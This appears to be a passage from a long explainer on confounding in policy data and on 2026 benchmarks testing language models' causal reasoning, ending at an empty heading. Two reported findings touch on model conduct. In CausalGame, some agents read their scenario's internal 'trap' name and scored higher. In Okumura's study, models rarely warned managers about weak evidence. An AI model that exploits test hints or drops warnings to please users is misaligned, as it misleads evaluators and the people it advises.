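Governments usually adopt a policy because of the conditions they hope to change. If a city hires police when crime rises, its records will show more crime when there are more officers, even if every officer prevents some. Comparing places with and without a policy therefore mixes the policy's effect with whatever led to its adoption. Social scientists have developed methods for separating the two, and test designers can draw realistic questions from their published studies and check a language model's answers against the findings. However, the model may have been trained on the study, so a correct answer can mean either that it worked out how the policy was assigned or only that it recalled the finding.

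### How a central bank can reverse a correlation

The Phillips curve describes how inflation depends on economic activity. When the economy runs hot, firms raise prices faster, so the true slope is positive. Central banks want to know the slope because it determines how much output they must give up to bring inflation down. The economists McLeay and Tenreyro showed in 2020 that a bank doing its job well can make the slope look negative. A simplified version of their argument needs two equations. The first describes the economy:

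π = κx + u

Here π is inflation above the bank's target, x is the percentage by which output exceeds its sustainable level, κ is the positive slope, and u is a cost shock such as a jump in oil prices. (The full equation also contains expected inflation, which drops out if people expect the bank to be back on target next period.)

The bank dislikes both inflation away from its target and output away from its sustainable level. It observes the shock and uses interest rates to choose the x that minimizes π² + λx², where λ measures how much it cares about output. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives 2κπ + 2λx = 0, which is the second equation:

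π = −(λ/κ)x

The records must satisfy both equations, so x = −κu/(κ² + λ) and π = λu/(κ² + λ), and all the data points lie on a line with slope −λ/κ. With κ = 0.5 and λ = 0.25, a cost shock of one point leads the bank to push output 1% below its sustainable level, and inflation ends up half a point above target. The observed slope is −0.5 even though the true slope is +0.5, so someone who took the observed slope as causal would conclude that cooling the economy raises inflation.

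Swings in consumer spending would reveal the true curve, because they change output without changing costs. But the bank offsets them completely, as the thermostat offsets the weather, so they don't appear in the data.

Real banks make mistakes, and the mistakes help the analyst. Suppose the bank misses its intended output by a random error e that is unrelated to the cost shocks. With the same numbers, x = −u + e, and a regression of inflation on output gives

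slope = 0.5 − Var(u) / (Var(u) + Var(e)).

If the bank's errors vary as much as the shocks, the estimated slope is zero and activity seems to have no effect on inflation. If the errors have three times the variance of the shocks, the slope is 0.25. It approaches the true value of 0.5 only when the errors vary much more than the shocks.

*Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) points out that the slope economists can estimate flattens as the central bank gets better at stabilizing inflation. A flat curve may therefore be a sign of good policy, and a bank that ignored a boom because the curve was flat could lose control of prices. This is an instance of the Lucas critique, Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that relations estimated under one policy will change when the policy does. Economists disagree about how much the critique matters in practice.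 Vansteenberghe cites one study that found its importance for monetary models modest and another that found the usual test unable to detect it in small samples.

One solution is to use surprise changes in interest rates, which correspond to e in the example. Another is to compare regions, because a central bank sets a single interest rate for the whole country and cannot offset a boom in one region alone. However, inferring the national slope from a regional one requires further assumptions about how the regions interact.

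### What a study design assumes

Researchers use a few standard designs to study policies that were not assigned at random. Each design works only if a particular assumption about how the policy was assigned is true.

| Design | Comparison | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | Changes over time in places with and without the policy | Without the policy, both groups would have changed by the same amount |
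| Regression discontinuity | Cases just above and just below a cutoff | The cutoff decided who got the policy, and nothing else changes there |
| Instrumental variables | Cases with different values of an instrument | The instrument is as good as random and affects the outcome only through the policy |
| Synthetic control | One place with the policy and a weighted mix of places without it | The mix shows what would have happened there otherwise |
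| Matching or adjustment | Cases with the same recorded characteristics | No unrecorded characteristic influences both the policy and the outcome |

Asking a model to choose a design is therefore an indirect way of asking how the policy was assigned. *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does this with 744 published social-science studies. The model receives the policy's name, type, region and dates, the study's aim and a description of the dataset, but no causal graph or data. It must choose one of five methods, define the groups to compare, list the variables and predict the effect. A second model, Gemini 3 Pro, compares the answer with the published design and awards up to 45 points, which the researchers rescale to a score between 0 and 1.

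To limit how much models could rely on memory, Shi and colleagues ran their main comparison of twelve models on 74 papers published in 2025. GPT-5.1 scored 0.578, the highest among models working alone. Its scores on the 670 older papers show where familiarity with the papers may have helped.

| Part of the answer | Points | Older papers | Papers from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | 10 | 0.529 | 0.493 |
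| Variable that measures the policy | 10 | 0.828 | 0.656 |
| Groups to compare | 10 | 0.726 | 0.535 |
| Control variables | 5 | 0.942 | 0.652 |
| Outcome variable | 5 | 0.924 | 0.658 |
| Reasons for the method | 2 | 0.525 | 0.530 |
| Predicted effect and explanation | 3 | 0.780 | 0.517 |
| Overall | 45 | 0.746 | 0.578 |

The researchers suspect that GPT-5.1 had memorized many of the older papers. If so, it memorized the variables they used much better than the reasons for choosing a method, since the method score hardly differs between older and newer papers.

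None of the twelve models working alone matched a simple baseline for identifying the method used in the 74 recent papers. Because 42 of those papers use difference-in-differences, always giving that answer would score 0.568. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 0.541. On the older papers, the same baseline would score only 0.36. GPT-5.1 scored well above that, but it may have read those papers.

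Part of the problem is that the answer key accepts only one method per study. One of the studies examines whether skilled, innovative workers made supply chains in 30 Chinese provinces more resilient between 2011 and 2022. It involves no policy, so it has no implementation date. Its baseline analysis follows the provinces over time, but the key lists its method as instrumental variables. A model could reason well about that question and still get no points for the method.

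Shi and colleagues also built a system in which several copies of a model take different roles, such as proposing a theory, simulating data and criticizing the result. It raised GPT-5.1's overall score to 0.665, mostly through better lists of controls and outcomes. Its effect on the choice of method is unclear. In the main results, the system scored 0.515 on this choice, barely above the unaided model, but a breakdown of its errors implies that it chose correctly in 52 of the 74 cases, or 70%. The most common mistake in that breakdown was choosing instrumental variables for a difference-in-differences study. This tended to happen when a policy had spread gradually and might also have been a response to local conditions, which is when it matters most how the policy was assigned.

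### Good estimates from bad designs

A model can reach the right estimate from a flawed study design, or choose a sound design and then miscalculate. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) scores the design and the estimate separately. Its 174 questions come from 73 political science papers and three textbooks. GPT-5.3 received each question with the dataset and a description of its variables, and could run code. It had to specify the full design, including the treatment, outcome, controls and type of effect, and then estimate the effect.

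GPT-5.3 named the right kind of design for 81% of the questions but got every detail right for only 37.9%. Its estimates were still fairly accurate, with a median error of 13.5%, and 83% of them fell inside the reference answer's 95% confidence interval.

| Design | Questions | Median error | Right design named | All details right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 67 | 9.7% | 94.0% | 59.7% |
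| Regression discontinuity | 44 | 21.0% | 95.5% | 11.4% |
| Instrumental variables | 22 | 50.1% | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Adjustment for recorded variables | 40 | 4.0% | 40.0% | 30.0% |

(The remaining question concerns a randomized trial, which GPT-5.3 got right.)

The 11.4% for regression discontinuity overstates GPT-5.3's weakness. In 28 of the 44 cases, the model used the wrong technical name for the effect at the cutoff, which need not affect the analysis. The bottom row is more troubling. The model usually misunderstood the assignment but still produced its most accurate estimates, so an evaluation based only on the final number would have ranked this category as its best.

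Most of those errors came from data on home visits to infants. In 24 cases, GPT-5.3 treated these data as a randomized trial and adjusted for nothing, when the correct design adjusts for 25 characteristics such as birth weight and the mother's education. Sawarni and colleagues think the word "assignment" in the question caused the error. The data come from the Infant Health and Development Program, a famous randomized trial, but statisticians later removed part of the treated group to create a practice dataset in which the treatment is no longer random. GPT-5.3 may also have made the error because it had memorized information about the original trial.

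GPT-5.3 also missed some natural experiments. In one study, researchers examined how growing up with sisters affects men's views on gender roles. The share of sisters in a family might be related to other family traits, so they used the sex of the next-younger sibling as an instrument, since it is close to random. GPT-5.3 identified the treatment and the outcome but proposed simple adjustment instead of an instrument. To find the instrument, it would have had to identify which part of a family's composition is due to chance.

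Other questions include more information about how the treatment was assigned. One asks for the effect of voting in one election on voting in the next, among people whose turnout changed because of "the study's experimental encouragement". The description adds that households received different mailings. To recognize the random mailing as an instrument, a model has to understand this text, but it doesn't have to discover how the treatment was assigned.

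*CauSciBench*, by Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, found a similar split between design and calculation with more than 300 questions from published studies, textbooks and invented scenarios. It graded the choice of method with an F1 score, which penalizes both missed and mistaken uses of each method and has a maximum of 100. Averaged over four ways of prompting, GPT-5-mini scored 54 on the published studies and 82 on both the textbook examples and the invented ones. The invented scenarios cannot have been in its training data, so memorized textbooks are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Acharya and colleagues attribute the gap to the published studies' messier data, larger number of variables and more complicated designs. Among the OpenAI models, o3 scored highest on the published studies, with 65.

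In uncertain cases, the models often defaulted to ordinary regression, which *CauSciBench* describes as a method that captures correlation rather than causation. Regression can measure a causal effect, but only if the data include every confounder. One question is how education affects earnings, using data from a study by the economist David Card. People who stay in school longer may differ in ability or family background, so Card used living near a four-year college as an instrument. The model is given only a column showing whether the county has such a college and has to infer why that column is useful. Because the study is well known, a model might also recall his method.

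### Naming the confounders

Models also did poorly at listing the confounders that adjustment requires. In Acharya and colleagues' test, four OpenAI models picked the right outcome variable in over 90% of cases, but the right controls in only 49% to 55%. GPT-5.3 left out necessary controls in 42 of the 174 questions in *CausalReasoningBenchmark* and included harmful ones in 10.

An older experiment suggests that it is not enough for a model to have read the answer. Huntington-Klein and Murray (2024), in *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?*, used the Coronary Drug Project, a trial of heart drugs that ran from 1965 to 1985. Among the men who received a placebo, the death rate was about 13 percentage points lower for those who took it faithfully than for those who did not. An inert pill could hardly have caused so large a gap, so the two groups must have differed in other ways.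 In 1980, the original researchers adjusted for such differences, but this reduced the gap only to 9.4 points. Later researchers reduced it to 2.5 points by choosing better confounders and using better methods.

Experts had already published several lists of the relevant confounders. When Huntington-Klein and Murray asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about the trial by name, both models mentioned the placebo group and many of the confounders from the 1980 paper. In the main test, the researchers left out the name, described patients who may or may not take "a certain medication X", and asked about 172 variables one at a time. In one version, they asked separately whether each variable was related to taking the medication and whether it was related to dying, and counted it as a confounder if the model judged it related to both.

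With those questions, Claude marked 80% to 86% of the variables that experts had chosen as confounders, but also 65% to 74% of those they had rejected. Another version asked directly whether a variable was a confounder, and reordering its multiple-choice options changed the result for 37% of the variables with Claude and 66% with GPT-4o. These models are now two years old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The experiment is still informative about recall, because the models could discuss the trial's confounders when given its name but had trouble recognizing them without it, and a person with an unpublished dataset has no well-known name to give.

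### Findings that go against intuition

A model that neither remembers a study nor works out the assignment may fall back on what usually seems true. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested for this with 40 well-known policy findings, some obvious and some surprising. One is that parents came later after Israeli daycare centers introduced fines for late pickup, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for. Another is that American laws giving people a right to carry concealed handguns increased violent crime, although economists still debate this.

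Four models answered each of the 40 questions ten times under each of five prompts. Of the 8,000 answers, 79.6% were correct, but accuracy was only 39% on the daycare fines and 38% on the right-to-carry laws. GPT-5.2 got 96.3% of its answers right and GPT-4.1 got 67.6%. Three people with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine, without access to the answers, each got 25 or 26 questions right.

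The overall accuracy overstates the models' ability because 14 of the 40 questions are yes-or-no questions for which the correct answer is always "no". The models got 98.7% of these right, but a program that always answered "no" would have got 100%. On the other 26 questions, which ask whether an outcome would increase, decrease or not change significantly, accuracy was 69.3%.

Asking the models to reason step by step raised accuracy on these 26 questions from 72% to 93%. The gain was 26.7 percentage points for obvious findings and 13.8 for counterintuitive ones, which went from 70% to 83.8%. The interpretation favored by He is that the models start from an intuitive guess, which the written reasoning only partly corrects. Taking the most common of ten answers raised accuracy on the counterintuitive questions only from 69% to 71.9%, so the models were repeating the same mistakes. But only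 eight of the directional questions are counterintuitive, and the two hardest cases are among them.

The wording of the questions may explain some of the errors. Each question is about what would have happened if the government had *not* adopted the policy. Fines made parents later, so without fines lateness would have decreased. A model can have the right finding, that lateness went up, and still be marked wrong for answering "increase". This would help explain why the models did about as badly on obvious findings as on surprising ones when given a plain question. It would also explain why step-by-step reasoning helped so much with the obvious ones, since writing out the steps makes it easier to keep track of the "not". If so, the step-by-step prompt fixed many errors of logic but had less effect on errors about what the policies did.

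The framing of the prompt also affected accuracy. Telling the models they were experienced econometricians lowered accuracy on the directional questions from 72% to 53%, largely because the models answered "no significant change" too often. When the prompt mentioned analysts who thought the policy had made no difference, accuracy fell to 34%, about the level of chance.

The models did no better on the most-cited studies than on the others, which He takes as evidence that the models have learned the findings but fail to reason with them. This is weak evidence against recall, because all 40 cases were chosen to be prominent enough to appear in training data. The prompt gives only the policy, country, year and outcome, so the models could not have used it to work out how each policy was assigned. It does not mention that researchers introduced the daycare fines as an experiment, or that state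 legislatures passed the handgun laws at different times and for their own reasons.

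## Misleading records and a budget of experiments

The models in those tests could only reason about policies that governments had already carried out. An agent, a language model that takes actions over many steps and sees their results, may be able to run an experiment instead. Two tests from 2026 give agents a distorted record and a limited number of experiments. In ACED-REPAIR the agent repairs a failing production system, and in CausalGame it designs drones. An agent can succeed at either task by trial and error without realizing that the record is misleading, or realize this and still fail, so the scores don't directly measure whether it recognized the problem.

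### A greenhouse with too little irrigation

Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *ACED*, generated 540 worlds for ACED-REPAIR. Each world is a structural causal model of a system, such as a greenhouse, a data center or a hospital ward, where a hidden cause has reduced the output. An agent receives a description of the problem and a list of about 25 controls and 26 measurable signals. Some controls act on the cause, while others only relieve symptoms, do harm or have no effect. The agent can measure 400 units as they currently run, or set any combination of controls on a fresh batch of 400. It can also analyze the data with code. After at most 15 experiments, it must recommend a repair.

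In one world, a greenhouse irrigates its plants about 12.1 times a day, when the best rate is 25.6. The shortfall keeps the plants from getting micronutrients, which damages their leaves and lowers the yield. The agent cannot observe the nutrient problem, but it can measure dead leaf tissue, a marker of it. Canopy temperature and soil moisture also correlate with yield, but only because of a hidden difference between groups of plants. Three treatments relieve the leaf damage without removing its cause. Raising the irrigation rate to 25.6 increases a typical unit's yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square meter per week.

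A repair passes if it achieves at least 90% of the improvement from the best repair the researchers' own search found. If the best repair is the new irrigation rate, a passing repair must gain about 315 of the possible 350 grams, so setting the right control to the wrong level may well fail.

The agent also has to give a causal account, in which it names a signal that marks the hidden cause, lists the decoys (signals that correlate with the outcome only through confounding) and says whether raising each effective control helps or harms. The account's score is the average over these three items, and the pass mark is 0.8. In the greenhouse, an agent that listed only one of the two decoys but got everything else right would pass, with (1 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.83. If it listed no decoys, it would score 0.67 and fail. The acceptance rate is the share of worlds in which both the repair and the account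 pass, and the fix rate is the share in which the repair passes, whether or not the account does.

### Nine hidden structures

Each world has one of nine structures, and a different correlation-based repair fails in each structure. The table gives fix rates for the three leading models. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted all 540 worlds once, or 60 per structure. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol attempted a subset of 54 worlds three times, so their figures are based on only six worlds per structure.

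| Structure | What is misleading | What works | Opus 5.5 | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded chain | A variable that shares a hidden cause with the outcome looks like a cause | Changing a setting further upstream | 53% | 61% | 61% |
| Selection | The record is missing cases in a way that creates false patterns | Comparing experiments instead | 58% | 56% | 50% |
| Confounded reversal | The correlation has the wrong sign | Moving the control the other way | 38% | 56% | 39% |
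| Instrument only | The cause is hidden, and only one setting reaches it | Finding that setting and its best level | 65% | 83% | 61% |
| Surrogate trap | One control improves the reported outcome but not the true one | Ignoring that control | 72% | 78% | 72% |
| Dose window | Too little and too much both do harm | Finding the level in between | 37% | 72% | 61% |
| Competing causes | Two separate causes each explain part of the loss | Fixing both | 2% | 6% | 0% |
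| Synergy pair | Two controls work mainly in combination | Combining them | 3% | 61% | 50% |
| Hidden subtype | A treatment helps one group and harms another | Treating by a measured marker, and fixing a second cause | 0% | 6% | 0% |

A past policy can easily produce the confounded reversal. Suppose, in an invented greenhouse, that workers give extra feed to plants under stress:

yield = 2 × feed − 5 × stress

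feed = stress + error

All quantities are deviations from their averages, and the error has a quarter of the variance of stress. A regression of yield on feed then gives a slope of 2 − 5 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = −2. Each unit of feed raises the yield by 2, but in the records it appears to lower the yield by 2, because the plants that got more feed were already doing badly. An agent that trusted the records would cut the feed. If the agent sets the feed itself on a fresh batch, stress no longer determines which plants get more, and the new data show the true effect.

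When a record contains only selected cases, the selection produces the false pattern, as with the phone app used mostly by people who were inactive or infected. More measurements of the same kind would not remove the pattern, so the agent has to compare batches from its own experiments.

The hardest structures were those with two independent causes and those that needed a different treatment for each subgroup. All the models nearly always failed on these, and in the worlds with competing causes they rarely recommended repairs for both. Of the six structures that don't require a combination of controls or a policy for subgroups, selection and reversal gave both GPT-6 models their lowest fix rates. Opus did much worse on reversal than on selection. The GPT-6 models were tested on few worlds per structure, so this is only weak evidence that a misleading record made the repairs harder.

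### Agents against a script

Averaged over three runs, acceptance rates were 43% for GPT-6 Astra, 32% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 17% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below 4%, as did all the open-weight models (those anyone can download): DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Maverick. Results also varied between runs. Sol's acceptance rates on the same 54 worlds were 43%, 22% and 31%.

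Chen and colleagues compared the agents with a script that does no causal reasoning. The script takes one batch of measurements and ranks the controls by how strongly they correlate with the outcome. It then tests the top three in both directions and searches for the best level of the one or two that work best. It repaired 51% of the 54 worlds, compared with 53% for Astra. On all 540 worlds, it repaired 52.8%, compared with 36.5% for Opus.

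The script can handle a reversed correlation because it uses the record only to decide which controls to test. A correlation with the wrong sign can still be strong, and testing both directions corrects the sign. The script therefore doesn't need to detect that the record is misleading. However, it solves none of the worlds with competing causes or hidden subtypes, and it is poor at explaining the cause.

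The script also has the advantage of keeping all its data, while an agent sees only its last result and its own notes unless it reloads earlier data with code. When the researchers gave Astra the full history of its investigation, its fix rate rose from 50% in its first run to 65%.

*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) reports a similar result on a different task, reconstructing a causal graph with a limited number of interventions. A classical algorithm did better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, although the paper presents these results as a check on the benchmark, not a judgment of the models.

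### Where the investigations stop

The simulator can grade any combination of controls, so the researchers could also see how far each investigation got. The table gives the share of the 54 worlds in which each model reached each step in its first run.

| Model | Tested an effective control on its own | Also tested it in the helpful direction | Ran a working repair | Recommended a working repair | Also explained the cause |
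|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 89% | 50% | 50% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91% | 87% | 44% | 50% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67% | 63% | 33% | 33% | 11% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67% | 59% | 15% | 15% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 54% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| All 12 models | 55% | 49% | 20% | 20% | 11% |

The GPT-6 models almost always found an effective control and moved it the right way. When they failed, they had usually missed a second control or the right level. Opus more often failed earlier. In about 40% of worlds it never tested an effective control in isolation, and in another 15% it tested one but not in the helpful direction. A reversed correlation would do harm by leading a model to test the wrong direction, and Astra lost only 5 points at that step.

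### When the question names the comparison

A companion test, ACED-QUERY, includes 50 simple questions, such as whether one variable has a causal effect on another. The agent has four turns and can again request measurements or experiments. Models that guessed without data got about half the questions right. With data, nine of the 17 models scored at least 96% in at least one of three agent designs (different ways of organizing the model's work). Claude Opus 5.5 scored 98% in all three.

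Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 96% and 100% on these questions but almost never repaired a system. If the question is whether A affects B, the test is to set A and look at B, so the agent doesn't need to consult a misleading record. In ACED-REPAIR, the agent has to choose which of 25 controls to test, in which direction and by how much.

The worlds in ACED-QUERY are also simpler and have no hidden variables, so the contrast does not isolate that difference. The models also rank differently. GPT-6 Astra, the best at repairs, scored only 62% to 94% on the simple questions, depending on the agent design. On those questions, how the surrounding software divides up four turns may matter more than the model's causal knowledge.

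### The antenna trap

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asks an agent to distribute armor over the parts of a drone. In most versions, the agent starts with a record of past flights that leaves out the drones that did not survive. It can then send out 200 drones of its own in up to ten batches, and it learns how many of them survive. Finally, it submits one design, which the simulator tries on 1,000 drones, and writes a report explaining its choice.

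In the best-known version, a working antenna emits signals that help the enemy find the drone. Storms can destroy the antenna, which makes the drone harder to detect. The best design therefore puts no armor on the antenna. But because the surviving drones tend to have damaged antennas, an agent may conclude that the antenna needs more armor.

The game's equations show how much this matters. The antenna has 50 points of health. In a storm that does 50 points of damage, each point of armor saves 3.5 points of health, up to a total of 40. With the default armor of 10, the antenna keeps 35 points, which adds 0.75 × 35/50, or 52.5 percentage points, to the chance of detection. With no armor, the storm destroys the antenna and the chance falls to 0.3 times its base level. If the base level were 10%, the drone would have a 62.5% chance of detection with the default armor and 3% without any.

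In one session, GPT-OSS-120B first assumed that more armor would help and raised the antenna's armor to 20, but only 6 of 10 drones survived. It then suspected that the antenna was revealing the drones and removed the armor, and 17 of 20 survived. Its final design had a survival rate of 82.5%, about the best possible. In another session, MiMo-V2-Flash started from a record with a nearly ideal armor value of 5. It raised this to 15, and 9 of 20 drones survived. It took the poor result as a sign that other parts also needed more armor, and its final design, with antenna armor of 10, had a survival rate of 53.2%. Both agents received evidence against their first idea, but only GPT-OSS-120B questioned whether the antenna should be protected at all.

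The other main version has a hidden confounder. Electromagnetic interference brings drones down and is strongest in zones where they fly low, so low altitude appears to be the cause. This version is modeled on the 19th-century observation that cholera was less common at higher altitudes. The actual cause of the disease was contaminated water at lower altitudes.

### How much the missing drones matter

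Thirty models played 14 versions of the game. The models included Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, GPT-5.2 and 5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.7 Max, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6. The paper dates from July 2026 and does not cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so its results provide little evidence about the strongest agents in ACED-REPAIR.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had an average survival rate of 68.0%, while the best possible designs reach 78% to 85%. Two versions lower this average a lot because conditions change between the trial flights and the final evaluation, so a design that did well in the trials can fail. No model got above 35% on either. On the other twelve versions, Opus 4.5 averaged 74%. On the six versions of the antenna trap, it averaged 79%, close to the optimum of about 82%.

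The researchers also ran the two main versions with a balanced record, which included lost drones, and with no record. The table averages results across all 30 models. In the single-turn condition, the model had to do everything in one program instead of reacting to each result.

| Record of past flights | Agents | Single turn |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors only | 63.8% | 65.4% |
| None | 67.8% | 66.0% |
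| Balanced | 72.5% | 72.6% |

Removing the selection bias raised survival by 8.7 percentage points for agents and 7.2 points in a single turn. This alone does not show that the biased record misled the models, because a balanced record also contains more useful information. The middle row gives stronger evidence. An agent that recognized the bias could ignore the record and do as well as an agent without one, but agents with the biased record did 4 points worse. This gap is small compared with the variation between runs, but it appears in both versions of the game. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents choose biased trials after seeing biased data, and so reinforce their first mistake.

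The reports look worse than the survival rates. Three language models graded the reports against a description of the true mechanism, using three criteria for causal reasoning, including whether the agent had identified the false correlation. On each criterion, 5% to 7% of sessions got full marks and 87% to 92% got zero. In the antenna trap, agents with better designs did give better explanations. The average score for identifying the mechanism was 0.05 out of 1 among the worst designs and 0.42 among the best.

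The grading may be too harsh. In one of the three sample sessions whose grades the paper prints, the grader gave zero for causal reasoning because it had no description of the true mechanism to compare with the report. The designs provide a check that does not depend on a grader. In 9.7% of the antenna sessions, the agent tried an armor value of 5 or less but submitted 10 or more. In one of these sessions, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 70% survival with a value of 5 and then went back to 10.

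Hints seem to make a large difference. In early runs, some agents found their scenario's internal name, which contained the word "trap". Their survival rate was 18.5 points higher on average than in runs after the researchers hid the name. The main runs may also have included hints. The prompt printed in the paper has the heading "Antenna Trap Experiment", and the agents' version asks whether more armor always improves survival.

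### Worlds where experience is no guide

Background knowledge helped people explain the asthma pattern, but an agent can't rely on it in ACED-REPAIR. The controls have realistic names and units, but the program assigns their causal roles at random. A gardener would expect soil moisture to depend on irrigation and to affect the yield, which is wrong in the greenhouse described above. An agent could even waste experiments by trusting what it knows about plants. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model would overlook a misleading pattern in the records of a real greenhouse.

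Chen and colleagues did this so that agents would have to find the cause by experiment. It also prevents a model from succeeding by recalling a familiar story. As a next step, they suggest worlds in which knowledge of the field narrows the search without revealing the answer.

CausalGame already comes closer to that. Real antennas emit signals that an enemy can detect, and real interference disrupts communications. The game also resembles a well-known story about the statistician Abraham Wald, who advised against armoring bombers where the planes that returned had the most holes. A model that applied the story here would leave the antenna alone. The models very probably knew all this, but most of their reports still failed to identify the mechanism. So the random roles in ACED-REPAIR are unlikely to be the only reason agents struggle with distorted records, at least for the older models in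 CausalGame.

### Seeing the problem and failing anyway

A failed repair can also hide a correct diagnosis. In three of the worlds with hidden subtypes, Claude Opus 5.5 worked out exactly which group to treat but left out the repair for the second cause, and these count as failures in the fix rate.

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) separates choosing experiments from interpreting them. The variables have meaningless names, there are no hidden causes, and the agent has to find which variables directly affect the outcome. When given experiments that changed one variable and held the others fixed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right set in 14 of 15 systems. When agents had to design their own experiments, 94.4% of the traceable errors in the main setting arose in the design. This supports the view that many agents fail because they do not collect the right evidence.

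But Sonnet also had trouble recognizing poor evidence. In another condition, the supplied experiments did not hold the other variables fixed, so a variable that affected the outcome only indirectly could look like a direct cause. Sonnet succeeded in only 9 of 15 systems, although it could have run further experiments to check. GPT-6 Astra, which had to design its own experiments, found the right set in all 15 systems of a shared test.

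The causal accounts in ACED-REPAIR are better evidence of recognition than the repairs, because they directly test whether an agent can identify the decoys. In their first runs, Astra and Sol each recommended a working repair in 27 of the 54 worlds. Astra's account passed in 22 of these and Sol's in 23. Opus repaired 21 worlds, but its account passed in only 9. In a world with one effective control, such as the greenhouse, an agent's account cannot pass unless it identifies some of the decoys. The GPT-6 models seem able to tell many false correlations from real causes after experimenting, while Opus often found a repair without explaining the problem well.

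This evidence has two gaps. In a world with three effective controls, an agent could pass without naming any decoy, since four correct items out of five give exactly 0.8. The acceptance rate also leaves out accounts that came with failed repairs, so it can't show how often an agent identified the decoys but then missed the right dose.

Every agent also learns from the answer form that the record contains false correlations, and is asked to list them. A greenhouse manager who only wanted a higher yield would not ask for a list, and without being asked, an agent that had found the right irrigation rate might never mention that the soil moisture figures were misleading.

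## Warnings in academic questions and in business advice

Whether a model warns about weak evidence may depend on the kind of help the user wants. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, compared how often four models warned about weak causal evidence when answering academic questions and when giving business advice. The models almost always included warnings in the academic answers and rarely did in the advice. Okumura concludes that the models can be cautious, but that a request for practical help suppresses the warnings. The experiment only partly supports this conclusion, because the two kinds of question also differed in ways other than purpose and none of the scenarios contained sound evidence.

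### Six stories about adopting AI

Each of the six scenarios links adopting generative AI to a change at a company, but none supports a causal claim. In one, consultants wrote reports 40% faster after adopting AI, but their firm may have improved its procedures at the same time. In another, a department with AI agents held fewer meetings, but it may have adopted the agents because it already wanted fewer meetings.

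In the academic version, the model gets a finding and must examine the data "from the perspective of causal relationships" and say whether the finding shows an effect. In the scenario about job cuts, companies that spent more on AI also cut more of their staff, with a correlation of 0.61, and the model must say whether AI caused the cuts. In the practical version, a manager wants to propose AI to a management meeting as a way to reduce staff, and asks, "How should we structure this argument?"

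The four models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model answered both versions of every scenario ten times in Japanese, for a total of 480 replies. Opus 4.7 then scored every reply from 0 to 3. A reply scores 0 if it treats the correlation as causal, 1 if it expresses a vague reservation, 2 if it names a specific alternative explanation, such as a confounder, and 3 if it explains what evidence is missing, such as a control group. Okumura counts a 2 or 3 as a warning. The paper does not print the replies, but its scoring guide gives "You should adopt it" as an example of a 0 and "A randomized comparison is needed" as an example of a 3.

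To check the scores, Okumura regraded 50 of Opus's practical replies without seeing their original scores. The two sets of scores matched for 90% of the replies and never differed by more than one point. But the check covered only one model and no academic answers, and at most 11 of the 50 replies contained a warning.

In a second experiment, Okumura repeated the practical questions and followed each reply with "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." The table shows the share of replies that contained a warning.

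| Model | Academic | Practical | Practical, second experiment | After reconsidering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 18.3% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 16.7% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 13.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

The extra sentence produced a warning in 71.4% of the Gemini replies that had none at first, and in 100% of those from GPT-5.5.

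### What the requests for advice left out

In the first experiment, 34 of the 35 practical replies with a warning came from the report-writing scenario. The other five scenarios produced one warning in 200 replies. Okumura attributes the difference to wording, since the report-writing request contains the question "How should we judge this?" while the others are for a recommendation or a rationale.

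The academic and practical versions also differ in the data they include. The practical request about report writing repeats the finding that reports took 40% less time, but the other five practical requests contain no data. Okumura's methods section describes the statistical content of the two versions as identical, although an appendix explains that the practical versions omit the figures on purpose. Each reply came from a fresh session, so a model that helped a manager argue for job cuts had not been given the correlation of 0.61.

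These models therefore had no faulty inference to catch. A careful adviser might still have doubted that AI would bring the expected benefit and suggested a trial with a comparison group, though almost none of the replies did anything like this. But failing to question a manager's assumption is different from overlooking a misleading pattern in data. In the one scenario that kept the data, three of the models warned in all ten practical replies and Gemini warned in four. One scenario is too little to separate the effect of the data from the effect of the scenario's wording, which itself invites doubt.

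The academic version also tells the model to think about causes, so its high scores reflect caution that the prompt asked for. Overall, warnings appeared in 98% of academic answers and 15% of practical ones, but the two versions differed in the instruction to consider causes, the data and the kind of help requested. Only a drop caused by the kind of help requested would be the suppression that Okumura describes.

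### Asking a model to think again

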